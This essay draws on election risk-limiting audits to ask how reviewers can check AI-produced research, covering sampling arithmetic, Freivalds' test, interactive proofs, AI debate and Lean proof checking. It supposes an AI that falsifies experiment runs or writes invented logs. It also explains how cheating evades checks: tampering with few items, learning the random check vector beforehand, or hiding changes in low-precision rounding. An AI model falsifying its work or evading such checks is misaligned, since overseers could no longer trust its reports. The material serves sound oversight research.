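# Random-sample audits of AI work when the AI may cheat and keeps the record

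## How election audits catch a dishonest count

A random-sample audit checks a large body of work by examining a small part of it, chosen at random. Accountants and factory inspectors have long used such audits, but election officials have a version with an unusually strong guarantee, called a risk-limiting audit. They draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until they have either strong evidence that the announced winner won or a complete hand count. The guarantee holds even if somebody has rigged every counting machine, provided that the paper ballots are trustworthy and nobody could predict which ones would be drawn.

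People who oversee AI systems have a related problem. These systems write code, run experiments and deliver research reports faster than anyone can check the work, and a system might falsify some of it or hide its failures. A reviewer who has time to check only a tenth of the work needs to know what they can infer about the rest if they find no problems in that tenth. Election audits are a good place to start because statisticians have spelled out the method's assumptions, so we can check which ones hold for AI work.

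Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, published the first paper on risk-limiting audits in 2008. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes trials of the method in four elections across three counties in 2008, and concludes that the procedures of the time were too complex for routine use on a large scale. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017 and Rhode Island followed in 2020, according to Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audits*.

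### From the machine count to the hand count

Voters mark paper ballots, scanners count them, and officials announce a result. Bernhard, who maintains a widely used audit tool, describes the stages of the audit that follows in *Risk-limiting Audits*. Without relying on the scanners, officials first compile a manifest, a list of how many ballots exist and which box holds each one. They then generate random numbers in a public ceremony, usually with dice, to choose which ballots to check. Staff pull those ballots and read them by eye.

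Officials then use the readings to calculate a p-value, which measures how likely it is that evidence this favourable to the announced winner would arise by chance if that candidate had not won. They keep drawing ballots and recalculating until the p-value falls to a threshold they set in advance, at which point they stop and the announced outcome stands. If it never falls that far, they read every ballot, and the hand count replaces the machine count.

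The threshold, called the risk limit, is the largest chance that the audit lets a wrong outcome stand. "Outcome" here means who won, not the exact tally, which is almost never perfect. Appel and Stark explain in *Evidence-Based Elections* (2020) that under a 5% limit, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. The limit applies only when the machines have reported the wrong winner, so it does not mean that one certified outcome in twenty is wrong. If machines rarely report the wrong winner, wrong outcomes that also survive an audit are much rarer.

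Election audits put the burden of proof on the announced result. Huang, Rivest and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods*, describe the audit as a test of the hypothesis that the reported winner did not win. Auditors may certify the result without a full hand count only if they can reject that hypothesis. If they instead presumed the result was correct, they would pass any result they failed to disprove, and a small sample would help a cheat. If the result is correct but the sample suggests otherwise, the auditors only have to do more counting, because only a full hand count can overturn an outcome.

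### Polling and comparison

Auditors can use the drawn ballots in two ways. In a polling audit, they tally the sample and check whether the announced winner leads by enough. They need only the winner's name from the voting system. In a ballot comparison audit, they compare each drawn ballot with its cast vote record, the machine's reading of that ballot.

A comparison audit requires more of the voting equipment than a polling audit does, but it needs far fewer ballots. Appel and Stark use the example of the 2018 primary for governor of California, in which the candidate who won the last spot in the general election led the next candidate by 618,215 votes out of about 7.06 million ballots, or 8.75%. At a 5% risk limit, a comparison audit would have needed about 80 ballots from the entire state if it found no errors, and a polling audit would have needed about 443. Appel and Stark estimate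 that each ballot takes roughly two minutes of work.

A comparison audit also requires someone to confirm that the cast vote records add up to the announced totals. Bernhard describes an attack in which a corrupt administrator announces false totals but hands over accurate cast vote records. Every sampled ballot then matches its record, and the audit confirms a result that the records contradict. Outsiders can catch this if they are allowed to add up the records themselves.

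### A race decided by one percent

Suppose the announced winner's margin, or lead as a share of all ballots, is 1%. One misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, which happens when a machine records a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. If the announced winner actually tied or lost, the machines must therefore have misread at least 0.5% of the ballots.

So if the outcome is wrong, each random draw has at least a 1 in 200 chance of landing on a misread ballot, and at most a 0.995 chance of missing one. The chance that 600 independent draws all miss is at most 0.995^600, or about 4.9%. If auditors draw 600 ballots and every one matches its record, they can stop, because a wrong outcome had less than a 5% chance of producing this result. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of voters, so 600 draws give the same assurance in a city as in a large country.

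As long as every ballot has the same chance of selection, the cause and location of the misreadings don't affect the probability that a draw hits one. A dirty sensor might cause them by accident. A hacker might put them all in one precinct, spread them thinly across a state, or confine them to ballots with faint marks, but none of these choices makes them harder to detect. Adding more misreadings makes detection likelier, and if fewer than 0.5% of ballots are misread, the announced winner is still the true winner.

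Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) model this as a formal game in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*. An adversary inspects all the ballots, sorts them into batches, labels them, and writes a machine record, which can be inaccurate as long as it meets a few constraints that the auditor can check. The auditor then draws a random sample of ballots. The audit meets its risk limit if, for every possible set of ballots and every adversary who has made the outcome wrong, the chance of approval is no higher than the limit. That chance depends only on the randomness of the auditor's draws, so nobody has to estimate how common fraud is or what form it takes. Testing the machines before election day doesn't provide this protection, because rigged software could count correctly during the test and cheat afterwards.

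### Why auditors draw more than 600 ballots

For the same 1% margin and 5% limit, Fuller and colleagues quote a practical figure of around 1,200 ballots. It comes from McBurnett's online calculator, *rlacalc*, whose inputs include the expected rate of each type of discrepancy. An audit that tolerated no mismatches would often end in a needless full count, because real counts contain small honest mistakes and staff sometimes fetch the wrong ballot.

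The course notes in UC Berkeley's *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* make it possible to calculate how many extra ballots each mistake requires. In their method, the p-value starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor for every ballot drawn. For a ballot that matches its record, the factor is 1 − m/(2γ), where m is the margin and γ is a safety factor slightly above 1. With a 1% margin and the notes' γ of 1.03905, this factor is about 0.995, and the p-value falls to 5% after roughly 620 clean ballots. If the machine recorded a vote for the winner on a ballot that a person reads as blank, the p-value nearly doubles, and auditors need about 136 more clean ballots to offset it. Four such mistakes bring the total sample to about 1,165. If the machine recorded a vote for the winner on a ballot marked for the loser, the p-value rises about 26-fold, and auditors need about 680 more clean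 ballots.

Auditors using the Berkeley method can recalculate the p-value after every ballot. If the announced outcome is wrong, the chance that they ever see a p-value of 5% or less is at most 5%. An ordinary significance test doesn't offer this protection, because someone who repeats it often enough will eventually pass it by luck. The Berkeley method relies on a result about gambling: a player who starts with one dollar in a game that is at best fair has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding twenty dollars. When the announced outcome is wrong, the evidence for it, measured as one divided by the p-value, behaves like that player's money.

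As the margin m shrinks, the sample needed for a polling audit grows much faster than the sample needed for a comparison audit. In a polling sample of s ballots, the true winner leads by about s × m on average, while chance moves the lead up or down by about √s. The lead stands out only when s × m is several times √s, so the necessary sample is proportional to 1/m². *DiffSum* (Rivest, 2015) gives the expected sample for BRAVO, a standard polling method, as 2 ln(1/α)/m², where α is the risk limit. For comparison audits, Appel and Stark cite a common rule of 7/m ballots at a 5% risk limit if no errors turn up.

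| Margin | Comparison audit (7/m) | Polling audit (2 ln(1/α)/m²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 70 | 600 |
| 5% | 140 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 700 | 60,000 |

The polling figures are averages. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) suggests drawing two to four times the average number of ballots at the start, for a 90% chance of finishing in one round if the reported result is correct. For the 2016 presidential race in Florida, where the margin was 1.24%, *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) estimates that a first round with that chance of finishing would take about 65,000 ballots under the BRAVO method and 46,600 under a newer one. In Alabama, where the margin was almost 29%, BRAVO would need 122.

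Audits also take more work when they sample larger units. Some jurisdictions cannot match individual ballots to machine records, so they draw whole batches and count every ballot in them. They need about as many batches as they would have needed single ballots, so the work grows with the size of the batch. Fuller and colleagues estimate that a batch comparison audit in Connecticut would take more than 500,000 ballot readings at a 1% margin, compared with the 1,200 for single ballots.

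### What the guarantee takes for granted

All of this arithmetic concerns the step from paper to announced winner. It says nothing about whether the paper deserves trust. Bernhard complains that the literature often leaves its assumptions implicit, and lists several, including faithful ballots, a complete paper trail and accurate hand counts. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) names uncompromised randomness and a known number of ballots too. Put together, and with the practical conditions that Appel and Stark attach, the assumptions are these:

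1. **The paper shows what the voters chose.** When people mark ballots by hand, the marks are their own. (Devices that print the ballot for the voter weaken this assumption.) The audit cannot correct for a voter who marked the wrong name.
2. **The paper is complete.** Every valid ballot is in the boxes once, with no extras, and officials know how many there are. They establish this through a compliance audit, in which they reconcile the numbers of ballots sent out and returned, check seals and custody logs, and confirm that the voters were eligible. Errors in the manifest can void the guarantee.
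3. **The hand reading is right.** Bernhard notes that researchers have found mistakes in hand counts, and that the audit literature has largely left this assumption unexamined.
4. **The ballots and the reported tally are fixed before an unpredictable draw.** Anyone who knew the sample in advance could cheat elsewhere, and anyone who could alter the tally after the draw could tidy up the sampled part.
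5. **A full count is possible.** Officials need the time and the staff to read everything, and the legal power to change the result.

Appel and Stark argue that if the first or second assumption fails, no procedure can limit the risk, and an audit of bad paper might even replace a correct outcome with a wrong one. They treat the audit as part of an evidence-based election, a principle that Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner introduced in 2012. It requires officials to find the true winner and give the public convincing evidence that they did. That evidence depends as much on a sound paper trail and compliance audit as on the statistics.

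The underlying property is software independence, which the cryptographer Ronald Rivest defined in 2008. A voting system has it if an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. In *Non(c)esuch Card-Level Comparison Risk-Limiting Audits*, Stark (2022) trusts only the paper and an upper limit on the number of ballot cards. He does not trust the scanners, the tabulation software or even the machinery that fetches ballots for the audit. Appel and Stark find software independence too weak by itself, because it matters who detects the error. A single voter may notice a wrong printout but be unable to prove it to anyone. They want systems that can produce public evidence of whether the outcome is right or wrong.

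### Experiment runs in place of ballots

Suppose an AI delivers a research report based on 1,000 logged experiment runs, and a reviewer has time to check 100 of them. The AI is the producer, the party whose work is being audited, and the reviewer is the checker. Most parts of an election audit have a counterpart in this kind of audit.

| Part of the audit | In an election | In the research report |
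| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported result | The announced winner | The report's conclusion |
| Item | One ballot | One run |
| Underlying fact | The voter's choice | What happened when the run took place |
| Record | The paper ballot | The run's raw log |
| Producer's reading of the record | The cast vote record | The run's line in the results table |
| Manifest | The list of boxes and ballots | The list of all runs, including failed ones |
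| Checker | A person reading the ballot by eye | A person or another AI that examines or repeats the run |
| Full count | A hand count of every ballot | A check of all 1,000 runs |

In the most favorable case, the arithmetic of election audits also applies to AI work. Suppose each run compares two training methods, and the report concludes that method A is better because it won 530 runs to 470. If A is not better, it won at most 500, so the AI must have misreported at least 30 runs. A random sample of 100 different runs has about a 4% chance of including none of those 30. The reviewer therefore gets roughly the assurance that a 5% risk limit gives an election official, provided the reviewer also checks that the table adds up to 530. If the reported score were 520 to 480, 20 false runs would be enough, and the chance of missing them all would rise to about 12%. Many research conclusions have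 no such margin, and then there is no set minimum number of runs the AI would have to falsify.

Expanding the audit after a mismatch is harder to apply to AI work than drawing a random sample. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026), a blog post on quality control for AI agents, objects that a policy of reviewing 10% at random doesn't specify what to do when the sample contains defects. An election official keeps drawing ballots, but a reviewer who has time for only 100 runs must decide beforehand how to treat a mismatch. Rejecting the report after any mismatch preserves the 4% figure, but it also rejects honest reports that contain one stray error. In an election, the full hand count prevents this.

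The largest difference between auditing an election and auditing an AI's work is who writes the record. Millions of voters mark the paper ballots that officials use to check the scanner, and a hacker who controls the scanner does not control what voters mark. Appel and Stark say that relying on electronic records made by the voting system itself amounts to "asking a defendant whether he is guilty". An AI that runs its own experiments may write both the results table and the raw logs, in which case a reviewer could find 100 matches in 100 draws even though some of the experiments never took place. The nearest election counterpart is a corrupt local official with custody of the ballots, whom Bernhard ranks as the greatest threat to an audit because that official can tamper with the paper.

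## Why one false step can escape a sample, and formats that expose it

The 4% chance that a sample of 100 runs misses all 30 false ones comes from a formula for sampling without replacement. The same formula gives a much higher chance of missing the problem when one false item is enough to change the conclusion, as often happens in code, mathematics and data analysis.

### The chance of drawing a bad item

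Suppose that k of n items are bad, and a reviewer draws m different items in such a way that every set of m is equally likely. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m items from n. A set that misses every bad item must come from the n − k good ones, and there are C(n − k, m) such sets. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad item is therefore:

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

If only one run is bad, a reviewer who checks m of n runs has an m/n chance of drawing it, so checking 100 of 1,000 gives a 10% chance. Each additional bad run cuts the chance of missing them all by about a tenth. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculate that the chance of drawing at least one is 41% with five bad items, 65% with ten and 99.6% with fifty. If the work and the sample both grow tenfold, the figure for ten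 bad items barely changes.

As with misread ballots, it makes no difference where the falsified runs are, so an AI can improve its odds of escaping detection only by falsifying fewer of them. Similarly, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that a cloud company secretly tampering with a client's model during training does best to tamper with as few parts of the computation as possible.

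All these figures are chances of drawing a bad item. A reviewer may still pass a bad item after examining it, so the chance of catching one is lower, by an amount that depends on the reviewer's miss rate.

### When one false step is enough

An election's margin sets a minimum for k, which at a 1% margin is 500 misread ballots in every 100,000. Most AI work has no such minimum. One false lemma breaks a mathematical proof, and one line of code can open a back door into an otherwise sound program. The table compares the two situations.

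| Bad items | Chance that 100 of 1,000 items include one | Lines to read, out of 100,000, for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 90,000 |
| 2 | 19% | 68,400 |
| 10 | 65% | 20,600 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 4,500 |
| 500 | almost 100% | 460 |

If only one line is bad, the chance of finding it equals the share of the work that the reviewer reads. Sampling is then no more efficient than reading until time runs out.

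Small flaws with large effects are common enough outside AI. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) mentions a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. In research on overseeing AI, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because one definition used conditional probabilities where it needed marginal ones, meaning the probability of each subclaim by itself. Someone who checked a random tenth of that version would probably have missed the definition.

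The reviewer decides what counts as an item, and this choice can change k. Suppose the AI scores its runs with a script, and one false line in the script turns 30 losses into wins. Then k is 1 if the reviewer samples lines of code, but 30 if the reviewer samples runs and scores each one from its raw log without the script. If the false line is instead in the part that adds up the scores, every run is sound and k is zero for a sample of runs. No such sample will expose the problem, so the reviewer also has to redo the addition.

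Smaller items help when a lie spreads over a stretch of the work. Jin and colleagues divided a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the neural network for a few training steps. In one calculation, someone tampers with 20% of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the client rechecks 30% of the blocks. The chance of detection is 51.4% with four-layer blocks and 76.3% with two-layer blocks, because the same tampering touches four blocks instead of two. However, when Jin and colleagues halved both the layers and the steps per block, the slowdown in training rose from 21% to 36%. And if the tampering fits inside a single layer at a single step, it touches only one block, so the chance of detection stays near 30% however small the blocks are.

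### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Computer scientists have another way to catch a single flaw, which is to put the work into a form where a lie in one place shows up in most of the places a checker might look. The script with one false line and 30 wrong scores is a weak example. A much stronger one is the test for matrix multiplication that the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

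Suppose an AI reports that multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B gives the matrix C. The checker does the following:

1. Flip a coin for each of n positions to make a random vector r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two answers differ anywhere.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI reports 51 in the last position. If r is (0, 1), the checker gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, and rejects C. The vector (1, 1) also exposes the error, giving 93 against 94 in the second entry. The other two possible vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 0), miss it because they multiply the column containing the error by zero, so a random choice among the four has a one-in-two chance of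 exposing it.

Each random vector has at least a one-half chance of exposing a false product, whatever the size of the matrices or the pattern of errors. If the entry in row i and column j is wrong, and the checker has flipped every coin except the one for position j, the two possible results of that last flip give discrepancies in row i that differ by exactly the size of the error. At most one of them can be zero, so the checker sees a discrepancy in row i at least half the time. With twenty independent vectors, a false product has at most a 1 in 2^20 chance of passing, or about one in a million.

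For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, checking the product with one random vector takes about 3 million multiplications, so 20 vectors take 60 million. Redoing the whole product by the schoolbook method takes a billion. Recomputing one entry takes 1,000, so a checker who instead used the 60 million multiplications to spot-check random entries would cover 60,000 out of a million. If only one entry were false, the checker would have a 6% chance of finding it.

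The test works only if the AI delivers C before it can learn r. If the AI knew that the checker would use (1, 0) in the small example, it could put anything in the second column. If the checker computes r from a hash of the AI's own work, the AI may be able to adjust the work until it gets a vector that misses its errors. The test also assumes exact arithmetic, but the hardware that runs neural networks rounds its numbers, so in practice a checker has to tolerate small differences. Jin and colleagues found that in bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, honest rounding differences are large enough to hide changes that alter a model's output. In the more precise float32 format, the rounding errors were at least a thousand times smaller, and the harmful changes stood out.

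### Interactive proofs and probabilistically checkable proofs

Computer scientists extend the idea beyond matrices by encoding work as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. Suppose the AI finds the polynomial of degree at most 999 whose values at 1,000 points are the results of 1,000 runs, then lists that polynomial's values at a million points, doing all the arithmetic modulo a large prime. If it changes one result, the new polynomial can match the old one at no more than 999 of the million points, so changing 0.1% of the original data alters more than 99.9% of the encoded version.

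An interactive proof uses this property in a conversation between a powerful but untrusted prover and a much weaker checker. The prover tries to convince the checker that a claim is true, and the checker asks questions that depend on fresh random numbers. An honest prover can always convince the checker of a true claim, but a prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one, whatever strategy it uses.

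The central building block is the sum-check protocol. Suppose the AI claims that a certain formula with 20 yes-or-no inputs, summed over all combinations of inputs, gives the total H. There are about a million combinations, and the checker can afford to evaluate the formula only once. They first write the formula as a polynomial, so that it accepts other numbers besides 0 and 1. Then they proceed as follows:

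1. The AI sends a polynomial s(x) in one variable. It is supposed to give the total over the other 19 inputs when the first input is x.
2. The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) equals H.
3. The checker picks a random number r and asks the AI to justify the value s(r), a claim about a sum with only 19 open inputs.
4. They repeat this for each remaining input. At the end the claim concerns the formula at a single point, and the checker evaluates it there.

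If H is false, the true polynomial would fail the addition in step 2, so the AI must send a false one. It agrees with the true polynomial at only a few points, and a random r is almost certainly not one of them. The AI must then defend another false claim, and then another, until it makes one that the checker can test directly. If each polynomial has degree at most 3 and the checker picks from a billion numbers, the AI's total chance of escape over 20 rounds is under 1 in 10 million, whether H was wrong because of one combination or half a million.

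Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that interactive proofs can verify any computation that needs only a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, even if it would take impractically long to run. His result assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. Later "doubly-efficient" proofs also keep the prover's work practical, but for a narrower class of computations.

In a probabilistically checkable proof, the producer writes out one long encoded proof instead of conversing with the checker, who reads a few random places in it. According to the PCP theorem of 1998, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise in their 2023 paper, a producer can encode any conventional proof so that the checker needs to read only three bits at a time. Each three-bit reading catches a false claim with some fixed probability, which doesn't shrink as the proof gets longer. If that probability were one in ten, 22 readings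 would give a 90% chance of detection.

In an interactive proof, the producer has to answer new questions as they arrive, while a probabilistically checkable proof has to be complete before the checker chooses where to look. The complete proof can be enormous, but the producer doesn't need to send all of it. Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali showed in the 1990s how the producer can publish a short fingerprint of the encoded proof and reveal only the places the checker asks for. This protects the checker only against producers with limited computing power, since an unlimited one could forge the fingerprint. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that descendants of this method, known as SNARGs and SNARKs, are already widely used.

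Encoding still takes a lot of computing resources for large AI models. Jin and colleagues cite proof systems that need thousands of times the resources of the computation itself, including one that can add as much as 15 minutes to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to produce a single token (a word fragment).

A deeper limit is that the claim has to be formal. The sum-check protocol works because the checker can evaluate a formula at inputs such as 7,391, even though only 0 and 1 originally had a meaning. Nobody can ask a lawyer who is judging whether a clause is fair a question like that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem and the PCP theorem are false for computations that consult a black box, and human judgment is a black box in this sense.

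### Conclusions that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues ask how much a checker can verify with a single prover when the work depends on human judgments or an outside database. They start from a negative result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who proved that no single-prover method for such work can cover every computation. The checker has to verify all the answers from the people or database if the conclusion depends on all of them.

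Their positive result applies to robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the answers change. The number of answers the checker needs to verify is then 1/ε times a factor that depends on how the questions build on one another. Robustness plays the same role as the margin in an election. A report of 530 wins to 470 is robust in this sense because it still shows a majority of wins if any 29 of the runs are false. A proof that depends on every lemma is not robust, because a single false lemma breaks it.

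Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy can sometimes add robustness. For instance, people can ask several experts the same question and take the majority answer, so that a single false answer can't decide the result. When later questions depend on earlier answers, Chen and colleagues also require the prover to send checksums of its answers at the start. Otherwise the prover could wait for the checker's requests and choose false answers to fit them.

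*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies similar mathematics to claims about an AI model's average performance. Suppose the model's owner reports its accuracy, and an auditor wants to accept the figure if it is within one percentage point of the truth and reject it if it is off by more than two. The gap between those limits, g, is one point, or 0.01. In the simplest version, the auditor picks 1/g² test cases at random, which is 10,000 up to a constant factor. The owner evaluates the model on all of them and reports the result for each. The auditor checks that the average of these results matches the reported accuracy, then re-evaluates only 1/g of the cases, which is 100 up to a constant factor.

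The owner needs 1/g² cases because chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The auditor can check far fewer because an owner who wants to shift the average by one percentage point must falsify at least 1% of the verdicts. If 1% are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can make either number much smaller.

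They work out several complications:

- If the test cases come from real users, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² fresh ones, though it evaluates only 1/g. If a public program generates the cases, the auditor can avoid that effort, but the result holds only for generated data.
- If the owner's graders and the auditor's graders sometimes disagree, the gap must be more than twice their average disagreement. Graders who contradict each other on 2% of outputs need a gap of over four points.
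- The owner must not change the model after it learns the test cases.

Couteau and colleagues' method audits rates, such as accuracy, fairness between groups or the share of harmful answers. It reduces the work of auditing claims with a margin, but it doesn't make a single flaw easier to find, because misbehavior on one input in a million barely changes any of these rates.

### Debate with cross-examination

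One bad clause can ruin a long contract, and only a person can say whether a clause is bad. For work like this, researchers have proposed having a second AI search for the flaw. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea in 2018 as "debate", in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed a version of debate with cross-examination. The first AI writes out every step of its work. The second either accepts the work or names one step that it considers false, and the judge examines only that step. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and a capable opponent can point to it. In a record of 100,000 lines with one false step, the judge reads one line, while a random sample would need 90,000 lines for a 90% chance of including the false one. The rules also allow questions to separate copies of each debater that cannot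 see the earlier messages, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates exactly how much a judge must read to check a logic circuit, a network of simple yes-or-no operations. One debater writes down the output of every operation, and the other names a faulty one. The judge reads that operation's location, stated output and two inputs. For a circuit of a million operations, this is about 23 bits, 20 of them for the location. The calculation assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds the fault.

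Human judgments vary from person to person, so the 2023 protocol has the first AI state a probability at each step. In one example, the first AI reviews research on caffeine and learning and must exclude studies with clear flaws. It estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would call a particular study flawed. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a panel of raters, and the first AI wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to 75%.

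This version needs a stability condition because small errors in many steps could add up to a wrong conclusion even though no single step is far enough off to lose a challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that if no answer probability changes by more than a small amount δ, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than K times δ. They call such a computation K-Lipschitz. The number of human judgments grows with K², and the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. Even for K = 1, the protocol's constants imply about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. Those constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version would need far smaller ones.

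The opponent must also be able to find the flaw. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its opponent knows there is an error somewhere but cannot locate it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in early experiments without anyone designing it. The 2023 protocol avoids it by requiring the first AI to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. In the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent instead assigns a probability to each subclaim, and the first AI must show that one of these estimates is wrong in a specific direction. If neither side can locate the flaw, the first AI loses. Correct arguments also lose if tiny shifts in the probabilities would change their conclusions.

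Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, at least one with an incentive to be truthful. Formal results on debate usually treat the human's answer as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption and states its guarantees in terms of how often a person's check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can win with acceptably accurate statements while choosing among them to influence what the judge learns about other matters, and that the amount it conveys this way can grow with every round.

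Experimental results are mixed. Several studies found that judges do better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time, but such an adviser is easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (July 2025) compared its own oversight methods with simply letting people consult a strong model that picks its own answer, and found no overall advantage for its methods. It also reports no known public test in which any protocol had beaten that simpler practice with human judges and a frontier model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a fixed difference in skill, but success fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that replacing the human judge with a small model to save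 money may lose the benefit of debate.

### Formal proof checkers

For mathematics and some software, a reviewer can avoid sampling. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the producer writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program checks every inference. Lean rejects the proof if even one lemma in 100,000 lines is false. The producer does most of the work, because it has to spell out steps that a human reader would fill in.

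Lean checks that the proof establishes the theorem as written, but not that the theorem is the one the reviewer wanted. Suppose a reviewer asks for a proof that a sorting program works, and the AI proves that the program's output is always in increasing order. A program that throws away its input and returns an empty list satisfies that theorem. The reviewer therefore has to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions. These may take up only a few dozen lines, but reading a sample of them isn't enough, because a single bad definition can make the whole proof worthless.

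The formal and informal versions can also differ for innocent reasons. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised the main theorem about their 2023 debate protocol in Lean. The formal protocol uses different constants and takes its random numbers from outside, whereas the debaters in the printed protocol generate them together. The paper advises readers who are unsure to trust the formal constants.

In the research report, Lean could confirm that the analysis script computes the intended statistic from the 1,000 logs. But the contents of the logs would be assumptions in the proof, so a log of an experiment that never happened would pass as easily as a real one.

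## Records written by the party being audited

A problem like the invented log already exists at some American polling places, where voters make their choices on a computer that prints the paper ballots officials will later audit. A hacker who controls the computer can falsify both the result and the ballots used to check it.

### Ballots printed by a hacked machine

A ballot-marking device is a computer that prints a voter's touchscreen choices on a paper ballot, which the voter usually feeds into a separate scanner. The devices make voting easier for people with disabilities and prevent stray marks. But hacked software can show the voter's real choices on the screen and print different ones. The scanner then counts the printed votes correctly, so every sampled ballot matches its machine record, and even a full hand count can confirm the wrong winner.

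Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, argue that no audit can show whether the machine printed what the voter chose. A compliance audit can establish that nobody has tampered with the paper since it was printed, and a risk-limiting audit can establish that the machines counted it well enough to find the winner. Only the voter knows what they chose, so the defence against false printouts depends on voters reading them.

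In an example from Appel and colleagues, a hacked device switches 5% of the votes in a race from one candidate to another, which moves the margin by 10 percentage points. If one voter in ten examines the printout carefully, and half of those whose votes were switched notice, 0.25% of voters, or 1 in 400, will ask for a new ballot. The other 4.75% of votes stay switched, and the margin still moves by 9.5 points. (They print 9.75, which counts each corrected ballot as one vote of margin instead of two.) A device typically serves fewer than 300 voters a day, so the average device would draw less than one complaint a day.

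Officials could do little with those complaints. A voter can't prove what they touched on the screen, and may be mistaken or lying. If officials cancelled every election in which 1 voter in 400 complained, a few dishonest people could get any election cancelled. An investigation might find malicious software, but it could never prove there was none. And if officials became convinced that the machines had cheated, they would have to hold the election again, because they would have no record of the true votes.

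Appel and colleagues name two kinds of public evidence that a voting system should be able to produce. A system is *contestable* if it can always show that an outcome is untrustworthy when faulty software has changed it, and *defensible* if it can show that a correct outcome is correct, whatever went wrong with the software. Hand-marked ballots have both properties if officials guard and audit them properly. If a hacker alters the printing template so that the ovals sit beside the wrong names, the scanner will miscount the votes, but a person who reads the ballots in an audit will see which name each voter marked.

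Georgia requires ballot-marking devices for in-person voting. After the 2020 presidential election, officials counted all 5 million ballots by hand, and the secretary of state said this reaffirmed the accuracy of the voting system. Stark (2024) objects that an audit cannot make an untrustworthy vote record trustworthy, and can only show that problems in a well-run election did not change who won. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found no reports of misprinted ballots. Three counts agreed on the winner, but all three used the same paper ballots, so they could not have revealed a misprint.

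### Whether voters notice an altered printout

In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested the defence in 2019. They set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and told 241 participants they were trying out a new type of voting machine. The machines altered one race on every printout. An observer noted who looked at the paper for at least two seconds and who told a poll worker about the error.

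| What the poll workers did | Participants | Looked at the printout | Reported the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing special | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| Put a sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| Asked people to check, before they voted | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| Said at the scanner that the paper was the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| Asked at the scanner whether people had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
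| Gave out a list of candidates to vote for, and said the paper was the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| Gave out a list, and asked whether people had reviewed each selection | 21 | 95% | 86% |

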